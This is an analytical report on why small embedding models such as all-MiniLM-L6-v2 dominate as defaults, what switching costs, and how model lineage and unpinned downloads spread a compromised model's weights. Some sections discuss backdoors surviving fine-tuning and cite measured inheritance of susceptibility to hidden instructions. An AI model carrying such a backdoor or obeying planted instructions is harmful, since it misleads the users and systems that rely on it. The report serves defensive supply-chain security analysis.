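Of the entries in the table, only Open WebUI and Chroma's Sentence Transformers wrapper use the original repository of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. ICER describes the model as preloaded in Open WebUI, so a new Open WebUI installation may not always download it.

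### What makes a model convenient as a default?

A default model has to work for users the vendor knows nothing about. Many of them have no graphics processor (GPU) to speed up the model, and some have only a laptop. LangChain4j's developers say they chose bge-small-en-v1.5 for its score on the MTEB leaderboard and because the quantized version takes up only 24 megabytes, small enough to run inside the user's own program. AnythingLLM's download of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is about 25 megabytes, and the company recommends at least 2 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B would take up about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so someone trying out a search tool for the first time would have a long wait while it downloaded.

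Small models are also much faster. Sentence Transformers publishes speeds for two models its developers trained on the same question-and-answer data, one built on MPNet and the other on six-layer MiniLM. On an ordinary processor, the MPNet model encodes 170 queries a second and the MiniLM model encodes 750. The MiniLM model is less accurate, averaging 51.83 on six search datasets, compared with 57.46 for the MPNet model.

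The difference in speed hardly matters for answering queries, since few company search tools get 170 a second. It matters more when someone adds documents. According to Mixpeek, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 takes about 8 milliseconds per passage on a processor, so a user who uploads 100,000 passages waits about 13 minutes. If an MPNet model is slower by the same factor as in the query test, the wait is about an hour. Vendors presumably worry more about losing users during that wait than about losing a few points of accuracy.

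Licences also matter because the Apache 2.0 licence of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the MIT licence of the BGE models let companies convert the weights and ship them in commercial products. A paid service requires every user to have an account, and it can't be the default in a program meant to work offline. Adobe points out that with a local model, documents stay on the customer's server.

Few models meet these requirements, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 isn't the only one, since E5 and GTE also have small English versions. E5 may be less popular partly because it expects a short label in front of each text, with different labels for queries and documents. Software that doesn't add the labels gets worse results. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 needs no label, and it came out one or two years before its small competitors.

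### Tutorials and sample code

Developers often start from an example and change only what they have to. A chatbot tutorial for Infinispan, a data store that can hold a vector index, sets the vector length to 384 to match all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Another tutorial, from Quarkus, uses a small BGE model. It mentions an alternative but stays with BGE "for simplicity". That is sensible in a tutorial, where the embedding model isn't the main subject, but readers who copy the code end up using the same model.

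Even instructions for using another model tend to use all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the example. Spring AI explains how to convert any model from the Hub, but its sample command uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is already the default. A comment in Qdrant's sample code explains how to replace the default BGE model, also with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

LangChain4j's developers warn that Easy RAG gives worse results than a tailored system, and they recommend it for learning and proofs of concept. They expect users to customise it later, but there doesn't seem to be any data on how many do. A weak embedding model causes no errors, so a prototype can go into production without anyone having compared its model with another.

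LangChain4j's Easy RAG default isn't the most popular of the embedding models it packages for Java. MvnRepository's *Artifacts using LangChain4j :: Embeddings (35)* counts how many published packages depend on each model. The quantized all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 112 dependents, the full version has 47, and the default, the quantized bge-small-en-v1.5, has 15.

The count of 15 probably leaves out projects that get bge-small-en-v1.5 indirectly through Easy RAG, so the comparison somewhat understates that model's use. MvnRepository also doesn't cover private company software. Still, developers who pick a model explicitly seem to prefer all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by a wide margin, even in a framework with a different default. Tutorials, habit and the model's reputation could all explain that.

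### What does it cost to switch?

Suppose a company has indexed ten million passages with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and wants to switch to a better model. It has to encode every passage again. At the speeds that Sentence Transformers gives for its MPNet search model, this would take about 42 minutes on a GPU (4,000 passages per second) or about 16 hours on an ordinary processor (170 passages per second).

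Those speeds are for queries, which are usually much shorter than passages. Mixpeek's figures for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are about 1,000 passages a second on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 125 a second on a CPU. The table gives both estimates. The passage columns assume that MPNet is slower than MiniLM by the same factor as with queries. The figures for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B are cruder. They assume that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the model has about 26 times as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

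| New model | GPU, query speed | Processor, query speed | GPU, passage speed | Processor, passage speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer MiniLM | 9 minutes | 3.7 hours | 2.8 hours | 22 hours |
| MPNet | 42 minutes | 16 hours | 12.5 hours | 4 days |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 4 hours | 4 days | 3 days | 24 days |

The new vectors also take up more space. At four bytes per number, ten million vectors take up 15.4 gigabytes if each has 384 numbers, 30.7 gigabytes if each has 768, as with all-mpnet-base-v2, and 41.0 gigabytes if each has 1,024, as with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. A company that keeps the old index running until the new one is ready needs room for both.

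None of this costs much money. If each passage has 256 tokens, the collection has 2.56 billion tokens. Encoding them all costs about $26 at one cent per million tokens, the price OpenRouter lists for BGE-M3. Encoding a billion passages would cost about $2,600. Computing costs alone therefore can't explain why a company would keep a model from 2021.

The labour probably costs more. Open WebUI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* describes what happens after an administrator changes the model and presses the button to re-index. For each knowledge base, the program

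1. deletes the existing vectors,
2. extracts the text again from the original files,
3. splits it into passages again,
4. encodes the passages with the new model, and
5. rebuilds the separate index of each file.

If someone has corrected a document's text in Open WebUI, the fresh extraction overwrites the corrections. The process skips files that users attached directly to a chat, so those files keep their old vectors until the users upload them again. The program can also report success even if some files failed, and the administrator has to read the server log to find out which.

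AnythingLLM's *Embedder Configuration* advises users not to change the embedding model once they have started adding documents, because they would have to delete the documents and embed them again. The setting also applies to the whole system, so one team can't try a new model in its own workspace while the others keep the old one.

Other parts of a system may also depend on the old model. ICER normally limits embedding models on its computing cluster to a vector length of 384, which rules out all-mpnet-base-v2. If a program discards results below a certain similarity score, someone has to choose a new cutoff, because different models spread their scores differently. Before switching, a careful company would also test whether the new model finds better passages in its own documents. A week of an engineer's time for this work costs far more than $26.

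Switching between two small models carries a different risk. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and bge-small-en-v1.5 both produce vectors of 384 numbers, so a database can search an index built with one model using a query embedded with the other, and it will return bad results without an error.

### Defaults change slowly

A software vendor has even more reason than its users to keep the same default model. If LlamaIndex changed its default, a program that doesn't name a model could start encoding queries with the new model after a routine upgrade, while its index still held vectors from the old one. The vendor can't re-encode collections on its customers' computers. It can tie each collection to one model, as sample code in Chroma's documentation does by blocking later changes to the model, but this protects existing collections by keeping them on the old model.

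LlamaIndex still had text-embedding-ada-002 as its default in June 2026, and its TypeScript version has the same default. OpenAI released that model in 2022 and has had newer ones since 2024. Pinecone, a vector database company, calls it a legacy model on its catalogue page *text-embedding-ada-002*. Qdrant's FastEmbed defaults to bge-small-en-v1.5, but in April 2026 the documentation for Qdrant's Python client still listed the previous version, bge-small-en, as the default.

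When vendors change a default, they don't always choose a newer model. Llama Stack, a server for AI applications that Meta started, used to fall back on an IBM Granite model with 125 million parameters. Its developers changed the documented fallback to the older all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A Red Hat ticket about replacing BGE as a default lists four preferred candidates, all from the Sentence Transformers account. The developers' first choice for evaluation was all-mpnet-base-v2, from 2021.

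Chroma's developers wrote that they had no plans to support a second default model in the same way. The company is under little pressure to update the default, because users who want a different model can load it through another library, and the others are unlikely to complain about a model they don't know they are using.

Examples are easier to change than defaults because nobody's existing index depends on them. In October 2025, the first code sample in the *SentenceTransformers Documentation* loaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2. By November 2026, the library's page on pretrained models opened with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Because these are different pages, they don't show exactly when the change happened, but the developers now present a newer model to beginners.

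Download counts show little sign of this so far, with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 still far ahead of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. A large immediate effect would be surprising, because the new example influences only new projects. Older projects continue to load the model specified in their code, and many tutorials on other sites still use the old model.

### Which models do coding agents pick?

AI coding agents now write much of the code that loads embedding models, and they could well increase the concentration on a few models, though there seems to be no published measurement of which ones they choose. Agents learn from public code, where all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is common, and may suggest it because it is familiar, as they do with libraries. Agents that look up current documentation may choose the same model, because Chroma's documentation, which includes an index file for language models, also gives it as the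 default.

Sometimes the agent doesn't choose a model. If it writes the one-line Chroma example from the start of this section, it uses Chroma's default model. But an agent can also compare several models on a company's documents in an afternoon and do much of the tedious work of re-indexing. Cheap agents might therefore make switching more common, at least where someone asks for it.

Researchers could settle much of this by asking several agents to build the same document search a few hundred times, varying whether the agents can read the web, and recording which model each finished program loads when it runs.

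### Do defaults explain the downloads?

No study seems to have tested whether defaults cause the concentration of downloads. The link is inferred because many popular programs use all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default, and it has far more downloads than any other embedding model. Vendors could also have chosen the model because it was already popular. AnythingLLM calls it "popular" when introducing its default.

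The vendors' copies are a strong reason to doubt that defaults explain most of the downloads. If most people who accept a default get the file from Amazon's storage, GitHub or a Java package, then most of the original repository's downloads must have another cause. The most likely one is code that names the model explicitly, such as the old Sentence Transformers example and the many programs and automated tests derived from it. A modest number of programs could produce a very large count if they start often and contact the Hub each time. If so, tutorials explain more of the downloads than defaults do, and defaults add many users whom the count misses.

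When a project such as Llama Stack changes its fallback model, researchers could test whether defaults drive downloads by comparing downloads of the old and new models before and after the release, using other models as a control. Hugging Face's request logs would make the test much better. The new Sentence Transformers example allows a similar comparison for tutorials. If sample code drives downloads, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B should gain most among users who have never loaded an embedding model before, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 should lose very few of its existing users.

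## How many other models descend from them?

Developers also use popular embedding models to make new ones. They train a copy further on legal or medical text, compress it for a phone or convert it for other software, and many publish the resulting derivative on the Hub. A derivative may inherit its parent's flaws. In mid-2025, none of the popular retrieval models had more than about 4,000 recorded direct derivatives, though the records leave many out. Most derivatives contain their own copy of the weights, so whether a compromised parent affects them depends on when their makers copied it.

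### How the Hub records descent

Whoever uploads a model can name its parent in a field called `base_model`. The field belongs to the model card, the documentation page of the repository. The Hub turns the entry into a tag that links the new model to the old one, and Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to reconstruct family trees. There are four relations:

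- A fine-tune is a copy whose weights have changed through further training.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed.
- A quantization is a copy with less precise numbers.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models.

The Hub uses the tags to draw a model tree on each model's page, with the model's ancestors and the number of its derivatives.

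These records depend on what uploaders enter, and the categories are fairly new. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) uses data collected in July 2024, when uploaders had no standard way to say whether they had fine-tuned or quantized the parent. A year later the four relations existed, but none of them covered a change of file format. For example, Qdrant couldn't correctly label bge-small-en-v1.5-onnx-Q, its quantized ONNX copy of the BGE model (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*).

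### Two lines of descent

The model tree for latentdivergence's *mole-minilm-l6-fp16*, a small model for a browser extension, has three generations. The first is nreimers/MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased, a six-layer encoder that Nils Reimers, the original author of the Sentence Transformers library, made by keeping every second layer of a Microsoft model. The second is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the third is latentdivergence's copy.

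Even this short tree contains two errors. It lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as a quantization of the encoder, although its developers made it by training the encoder further. It also omits a step: latentdivergence took the weights from a converted version published by another account, onnx-community. If someone had altered that version, an investigator following the tree upwards would look in the wrong repository.

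The other line starts with Microsoft's MPNet, from which the Sentence Transformers developers made all-mpnet-base-v2. Among that model's closest relatives, Zhang and Bollegala found one fine-tuned on legal text and another fine-tuned to judge how similar two sentences are. A related multilingual MPNet model has versions for Filipino, Polish and Catalan, and one for medical text. Some fine-tuned models have been fine-tuned again. For example, GIST is a fine-tune of bge-small-en-v1.5, and someone else has fine-tuned GIST.

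Some descendants of embedding models are not embedding models. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child had different tasks in 23% of the cases they compared. When they differed, feature extraction was usually the parent's task and classification the child's. A family of several hundred models may therefore include many classifiers that nobody uses for search.

### Derivative counts

None of the large lineage studies gives separate derivative counts for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2 or the E5, BGE and GTE checkpoints, but the rankings in two of them set an upper limit. Chen and colleagues list the ten models with the most direct derivatives on 25 June 2025. No retrieval model is on the list, and the tenth model, an Arabic version of BERT, had 3,997, so each of the leading retrieval models must have had at most that many recorded direct derivatives. A similar list by Stalnaker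 and colleagues puts the limit at 1,469 in July 2024.

Two general-purpose encoders do appear on both lists.

| Model | Direct derivatives, July 2024 | Direct derivatives, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| distilbert-base-uncased | 5,240 | 9,205 |
| bert-base-uncased | 1,576 | 5,483 |
| Tenth model on the list (upper limit for retrieval models) | 1,469 | 3,997 |

Chen and colleagues count 9,510 models in the family of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. About 97% of its descendants derive from it directly, and 99.55% of the links in the family are fine-tunes. In the family of Llama-3.1-8B, a large text generator from Meta, 41% of the links are quantizations, which compress the model. The difference makes sense, because few people need to compress a model like DistilBERT that already runs on a laptop. Families of small embedding models probably look more like DistilBERT's, although converted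 copies for browsers and phones may be more common among them.

A model can have many derivatives that few people use. In July 2024, 2,348 models on the Hub were named distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-emotion. They look like uploads of the same tutorial exercise, and most probably have no users.

### What the large studies measured

Five studies have traced which models on the Hub descend from which, and they differ mainly in the evidence they use. Three of them, by Laufer, Stalnaker and Chen and their respective colleagues, used the parent models that uploaders declared. In *HuggingGraph*, Rahman, Hu and colleagues (2025) also searched model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to check the ancestry of 2,875 popular models by hand, because the Hub's metadata often omits it.

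| Study | Date of data | Models | Main result on descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues | July 2024 | 760,460 | 15.4% name a parent |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million | Some families span nearly 40 generations |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 June 2025 | 1.82 million | 29.8% name a parent |
| Rahman and colleagues | 30 June 2025 | 334,020, plus 68,634 datasets | 305,636 derived models |
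| Longpre and colleagues | June 2020 to August 2025 | 2,875 | At least 41% of downloads go to derived models |

The share of models with a declared parent nearly doubled in the year between Stalnaker's data and Chen's. Developers may have made more derivatives, but the records may also have improved. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivatives' model cards mention automatic generation, and when training software writes the card, it can also fill in the parent.

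In the most detailed count, Chen and colleagues found 540,838 derived models, of which 79.0% were fine-tunes (including adapters), 18.6% quantizations and 2.4% merges. They give the same figure for the number of links between parents and derived models, which must be slightly too low because a merged model has at least two parents. The links form 25,184 families, four fifths of which have five models or fewer, while 117 have more than 1,000. A few parents therefore account for a large share of the derived models, just as a few models account for most downloads.

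Rahman and colleagues collected their data in the same week but found only 334,020 connected models, compared with Chen's 566,022. Their most-used parent, the text generator Mistral-7B-v0.1, has 1,093 direct derivatives, while Chen's most-used parent has 32,497. Mistral's derivatives consist of exactly 300 fine-tunes, 300 adapters, 300 merges and 193 quantizations. The number 300 recurs for other models, so the collection software probably stopped after 300 results per relation, which may explain the lower counts. Chen's counts are therefore better for very popular parents.

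Rahman and colleagues also report that 61% of the models and datasets in their graph belong to one connected group. They ignored the direction of the links when forming the group, so a compromise couldn't spread through all of it. For example, two fine-tunes of the same parent count as connected, but altering one doesn't change the other.

The studies disagree most about downloads. According to Chen and colleagues, 15% of downloads go to models with a declared parent. In Longpre and colleagues' hand-checked sample, 41% go to derived models (21% to fine-tunes, 16% to models that had another round of general pretraining and 4% to quantizations). About 7% go to models that developers have derived more than once. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the samples and the method of counting downloads differ. Missing declarations probably explain part of the gap, since the annotators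 also looked for parents in papers and code repositories.

These studies focus on text generators and cover embedding models only briefly. Rahman and colleagues found several embedding models among those trained on the most datasets, including one trained on 108 and another on 88. Such a model can inherit problems from its training data as well as from its parent, but a model tree doesn't show datasets.

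### How similar are the published encoders?

A different approach is to ignore the declarations and compare what the models do. Zhang and Bollegala started with the Hub's 2,000 most-downloaded sentence encoders in November 2025 and ran the 1,101 that loaded correctly on the same 10,000 English sentences. If $A$ is the table of resulting vectors, with one row per sentence, they computed

$$G=AA^{\top},\qquad \rho=\frac{G}{\operatorname{Tr}(G)}$$

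Each entry of $G$ is the dot product of two sentences' vectors, so $G$ describes which sentences the model treats as similar. Dividing by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, removes differences in overall scale. $G$ always has 10,000 rows and columns, so models can be compared even if their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

They then measured how far each $\rho$ is from the $\rho$ of an imaginary encoder that treats all sentences as unrelated. The measure, quantum relative entropy, splits into 10,000 parts, one per sentence. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding parts.

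| Model | Relative | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Upload under an Intel-related testing account | 0.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | all_datasets_v4_mpnet-base | 0.0003 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Fine-tune for legal text | 0.044 |
| BGE's large English model | ember-v1 | 0.047 |
| BGE's large English model | Fine-tune for medical text | 0.129 |
| GIST | gte-small (three uploads) | 0.049 each |
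| GIST | NSFW-GIST-small, a fine-tune of GIST | 0.070 |

A distance of zero almost certainly means that someone copied the model, but it doesn't prove that the files are identical. For example, the imaginary model from the first section that outputs its two numbers in the opposite order would also have a distance of zero from the original.

Larger distances are weaker evidence of descent. The three uploads of gte-small are closer to GIST than GIST's own fine-tune is, yet GIST comes from a BGE model. Zhang and Bollegala attribute the resemblance to similar designs and training methods. The map is good at finding undeclared copies, but it can't replace a record of who made each model and from which file.

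### How incomplete are the records?

Chen and colleagues checked 378 popular text generators by hand. Of the 177 that named a parent, 172 named the right one (97.2%). Of the 201 that named none, 79 had one. Only 68.5% of the actual derivatives therefore had a correct link. If the same rates held for embedding models, a parent with 1,000 recorded derivatives would have about 1,400. The rates could easily be worse for embedding models, because people often convert them to other formats and the Hub has no label for such conversions.

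Several copies of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 show how links go missing. The model card of intextus' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2-GGUF*, a conversion to another format, names its source model in the text, but the Hub warns that the card's metadata is empty or missing, so a program that reads only the metadata would find no parent. The user sox90 has published a model with the same name as the Sentence Transformers original, and its model tree lists only the older nreimers encoder. The uploader may have copied the original's card, which lists that encoder as the parent. The tree therefore shows the copy as a sibling of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 instead of its child.

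Descendants are also harder to trace because uploaders usually identify a parent by its account and model name, and either can change. Stalnaker and colleagues found 596 models that had changed names, and 2,501 references that they couldn't match to any model on the Hub. In 16,477 cases the uploader gave only the model's name without the account. One such name, roberta-base, belonged to 40 models. The Hub didn't seem to check the entries, since 675 models were listed as their own parent.

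Most of these gaps make the counts too low. The largest may be models that never appear on the Hub, such as a company's private fine-tune. MobileTransformers, an Android toolkit, offers a package made from the Sentence Transformers model that users can fine-tune on a phone, merging the changes into its weights. Each user who does this creates a derivative that outsiders can't count.

Wrong declarations of a model's parent also add false links to the tree, and abandoned exercises make a family look more important than it is. Missing links are worse for security, because an investigator can dismiss a false link by checking one model but has no reason to look at a derivative that the tree doesn't show.

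### When does a compromise reach a derivative?

A fine-tune, quantization or merge has its own weights, which its maker computed from a copy of the parent's. An attacker who alters the parent later doesn't change the derivative. But if the parent was already altered when the maker copied it, the derivative contains the altered weights or something computed from them, even after the parent is repaired or deleted.

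Adapters are the exception because they hold only the extra weights, so a program that uses one also has to load the parent. Unless the program loads a fixed revision or a saved copy, it gets whatever the parent's repository contains that day. About a quarter of the derived models in Rahman and colleagues' graph are adapters, though the share is probably lower among small embedding models, which take little compute to fine-tune in full.

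Suppose a popular embedding model has four derivatives. An attacker replaces its weights on 8 June, and the maintainers restore the originals a week later.

| Derivative | How its maker built it | Altered weights on 12 June? | Altered weights on 1 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal model | Fine-tuned a copy saved in May, published on 12 June | No | No |
| Multilingual model | Fine-tuned a copy downloaded on 10 June, published the same day | Yes | Yes |
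| Phone model | Quantized the multilingual model in August | Not yet made | Yes |
| Adapter | Published in January, loads the newest parent at every start | Yes | No |

The model tree shows all four as descendants without distinguishing the clean ones from the affected ones. Publication dates would also mislead an investigator, because the legal model came out during the attack but is clean, and the phone model is affected even though it came out two months after the repair. The difference depends on when each maker downloaded the parent, which the Hub doesn't publish. A link in the tree therefore shows that a model could have inherited the altered weights, but someone has to examine the model to find out whether it did.

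If the maintainers had deleted the parent on 15 June instead of restoring it, the multilingual and phone models would have kept working with altered weights. The adapter would have stopped working wherever no one had saved a copy of the parent. Deletion could also make the affected models harder to find. Chen and colleagues observed that users deleted 127 parent models in an average week, which left 528 downstream models untraceable.

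A short attack would affect only a small part of an established family. Across the Hub, an average of 7,432 new derivatives appeared each week in spring 2025, about 1.4% of the total at the end of June. In a family of 1,000 derivatives growing at the same rate, a one-week attack would affect about 14 new ones, plus any adapters that load the newest version of the parent. Those 14 could have descendants of their own. A backdoor present since the first release would be far worse, because every derivative would have been made from compromised weights.

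The same reasoning applies to exact copies, including those that software vendors host. latentdivergence keeps a separate copy so that nobody else can rename or delete the model the extension depends on. ANEForge, a project for running models on Apple's AI chips, offers a copy of the Sentence Transformers model with byte-identical weights. If the original was bad when it was copied, each owner would have to replace their copy separately.

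The number of affected systems also depends on how many people use each derivative, and most derivatives have few users. When Chen and colleagues divided each line of descent into three equal parts, models in the first part averaged 469,382 downloads, compared with 1,029 for those in the last part.

### Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to give better results on a new set of examples. If the backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in those examples, nothing in the training directly removes the hidden behaviour, although the training may weaken it by accident. None of the five lineage studies tested this, but Chen and colleagues measured how three other weaknesses pass from parent to child in text generators: making things up, giving in to harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in a text. In 16 pairs where the developer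 had trained only a small set of weights, the child behaved almost exactly like the parent, and the median change in the success rate of hidden instructions was zero. In 19 pairs where the developer had retrained all the weights, that rate rose by 16 to 36 percentage points, so full retraining can make an inherited weakness much worse.

The results suggest that the type of derivative matters. Quantized models with four or eight bits per number mostly kept their parent's weaknesses, so a compressed copy of a compromised model is likely to be compromised too. Merged models were harder to predict. They tended to resemble either their best or their worst parent, so testing only one parent reveals little about the merged model. Embedding models may behave differently, though, and a planted backdoor isn't the same as a general weakness.

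## What happens downstream when a popular model's files change?

A change to a popular model's files doesn't immediately affect programs that have already loaded the model, because they keep the weights in memory, where the Hub can't replace them. A program gets the new files only when it starts and checks for the newest version, so the change spreads as fast as users restart and install their software. New code can harm a machine as soon as it runs, but new weights usually have to work with an index produced by the old weights, which limits what an attacker can change without anyone noticing.

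### From a name to files on disk

The line of code that loads all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gives only the name of a repository. Sentence Transformers and Transformers, the more general library it builds on, both leave the download to a third library, huggingface_hub. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains how that library gets a file and saves it on disk. A developer can set an option called `revision` to a branch, a tag or a commit hash, but Hugging Face's *Downloading files* lists no revision as the default, and the library then uses "main". With an internet connection, it works through these steps:

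1. It sends the Hub a short request about each file. The reply includes the commit hash that "main" currently refers to and a fingerprint of the file's contents.
2. It looks for that fingerprint among the files it has already saved.
3. If it finds a match, it reuses the saved file. Otherwise it downloads the new one.
4. It writes the commit hash into a small text file named "main" and makes a folder for that revision, with links to the right files.
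5. The program loads the model from that folder.

The fingerprint is a hash, a code that changes if any byte of the file changes. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the library names each saved file after its fingerprint, so two revisions can share an unchanged file. If a maintainer of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 edits a configuration file of a few hundred bytes, the repository gets a new commit hash, but the 90.9-megabyte weights file keeps its fingerprint. A program that has already saved the model then downloads only the configuration file.

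The huggingface_hub library keeps the previous version of a file when it downloads a new one, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. It also uses saved files if it can't reach the Hub. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download* shows the same fallback when the Hub has a server error or refuses access to a private repository. If Hugging Face blocked access to a malicious repository, machines that had already saved its files could therefore keep using them.

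Given a full 40-character commit hash, the library can skip the first step and go straight to the folder for that revision. It treats a shortened hash such as c21050a like a branch name and has to look it up.

### When does each program get the new version?

Suppose an attacker alters the weights in a popular model's repository at noon on Monday, and the maintainers restore the originals at noon on Thursday. The table shows what happens to six programs that use the model. An image is a stored template from which containers start.

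| Program | First loads the altered weights | Goes back to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Service that runs from Sunday to Friday without a restart | Never | – |
| Container with an empty disk that restarts every night | Monday night | Thursday night |
| Server with a saved copy that restarts on Wednesday | Wednesday | At its next restart, perhaps weeks later |
| Image built on Tuesday with the model inside and update checks off | When it first starts | When someone builds a new image |
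| Offline machine with a copy from last year | Never | – |
| New installation on Tuesday, pinned to an older commit hash | Never | – |

Frequent restarts make a program more likely to load the altered weights, but also shorten the time it uses them. The server that restarts on Wednesday could keep using the altered weights long after the repair. When it restarts again, it won't need to download the originals, since they are still on its disk.

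Storing the model in a container image doesn't by itself pin the version. If update checks are on, a container started from that image contacts the Hub and behaves like the server with a saved copy.

Two parts of one retrieval system can also end up with different versions of the model. Many companies run one program that answers queries all day and another that encodes new documents at night. If the second program starts afresh each night, it loads the altered weights on its next run, while the first may go on using the originals for weeks. The index then contains vectors from both versions, and queries match only the older vectors properly. Restoring the repository doesn't fix the vectors already produced with the altered model, so the company has to find the documents it added in that period and encode them again.

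### How many projects pin a revision?

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular open-source projects that use pre-trained models for their main functions. Only 47 of them, about 12%, named a model version, all in source code. This is the best available figure, and given the sample size, the true share among similar projects is probably between 9 and 15%.

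The sample covers much more than retrieval, including many image models, and some projects load models from PyTorch Hub, a smaller hub separate from Hugging Face. Yasmin and colleagues also counted any version tag as a pinned version, so fewer than 12% may be protected from an owner who moves a tag. Companies could pin more often than open-source projects because they have more to lose from a sudden change, but there doesn't seem to be public data on this.

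The other 88% do not necessarily receive every change. Some probably run offline or load the model from a folder of their own, and abandoned projects receive nothing because nobody runs them. The more worrying finding may be that 58.9% of the projects mention their models only in source code, not in documentation or configuration files. After an attack, their owners would have to search the code to find out whether they use the affected model.

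Projects that don't pin a version rely on repositories staying the same, but many repositories change. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined the history of 52,227 models.

| Type of file | Share of all changes | Models with such a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 40.87% | 32.81% |
| Data and configuration | 34% | 32.85% |
| Code | 1% | 1.58% |

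Some of these changes were probably harmless, such as adding the same weights in another format or correcting a mistake soon after the first upload. The study also found that many developers publish a new version in a new repository. For example, the BGE models bge-small-en and bge-small-en-v1.5 have separate repositories. The Hub doesn't guarantee that the weights behind a name will never change, though developers who have seen only this kind of update may reasonably assume so.

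### Changed weights and changed code

Whether altered weights can harm the machine that loads them depends on the file format. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of every table of numbers in the model. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves.

In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, the largest table has a row of 384 numbers for each of 30,522 word pieces. At four bytes per number, it takes up 30,522 × 384 × 4 = 46,881,792 bytes, about half of the file. A program that opens the file reads the header and copies the numbers into memory without executing anything from the file.

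Pickle files are riskier because loading one runs instructions stored in the file. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked instructions outside a limited list. The Transformers library also loads safetensors instead of pickle when a repository contains both. An attacker who altered only the pickle copy of a model's weights would therefore not affect most users of current software. Altering only the safetensors copy would likewise not affect programs that load the ONNX version.

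Transformers and Sentence Transformers ignore Python files in a repository unless the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true, in which case the library downloads and runs them. The setting also covers code that the developer hasn't read. If the code on "main" changes, the program runs the new version the next time it starts, although Transformers prints a warning when it downloads a new file.

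Most of the popular models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, E5, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding, don't need this setting because their architectures are already part of Transformers. The exceptions include Alibaba's gte-base-en-v1.5 and gte-large-en-v1.5, whose instructions include turning the setting on, and Nomic AI's nomic-embed-text-v1.5. The three original English GTE models don't need it.

The two newer GTE models are also harder to pin because their code is in a different repository from their weights. Setting `revision` to a commit hash pins the weights, but the Transformers library still loads the newest code unless the developer also sets `code_revision`. A developer could easily overlook this second option and believe that the whole model was pinned.

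Recovery is also different for code and weights. A program that loaded altered weights is back to normal once someone restarts it with the originals and replaces any bad vectors in the index. Malicious code may have copied documents or passwords within seconds of starting, and restoring the repository doesn't undo that.

### Old vectors, new weights

Suppose an index contains two documents with the vectors A = (0.8, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.8). The model's old weights turn a query into (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.8 to A and 0.6 to B, so A ranks first. After an update, the new weights turn the same query into (0, 1). The similarities are now 0.6 and 0.8, so B ranks first, although neither document has changed.

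How far can a query move before the order changes? If $q$ is the old query vector and $q'$ the new one, A's lead over B changes by $(q'-q)\cdot(A-B)$. This can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so A stays first as long as

$$\lVert q'-q\rVert<\frac{q\cdot(A-B)}{\lVert A-B\rVert}$$

A leads by 0.2, and the distance between A and B is about 0.283, so the query can move by up to 0.2 / 0.283 ≈ 0.71 in any direction without B overtaking A. The update moved it by 1.41. If A had led by only 0.01, a move of 0.035 could have been enough to change the order. Large collections contain many near-ties, so even a small change in the weights will reorder some results. Users are unlikely to notice when two almost equally good passages swap places, but they will notice if most searches return irrelevant passages.

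Replacing the weights with those of another model has the second effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, measured how much quality an operator loses by keeping the old index, even with an adapter, a learned function that translates the new model's query vectors into the old model's space. (These adapters are unrelated to the ones that developers publish as derivatives.) One test moved a million passages from a MiniLM model to a BGE model and measured Recall@10, the share of the relevant passages that appear in the top ten.

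| Model for queries | Model behind the index | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | MiniLM | 0.83 |
| BGE | BGE | 0.88 |
| BGE, with the best of five types of adapter | MiniLM | about 0.56 |
| BGE, with a simple rotation as the adapter | MiniLM | about 0.41 |

The company would have done better to keep the old model. Zhao and colleagues tested pairs of models and found that an adapter beat the old model only when both came from the Qwen3-Embedding family, and then by a negligible amount.

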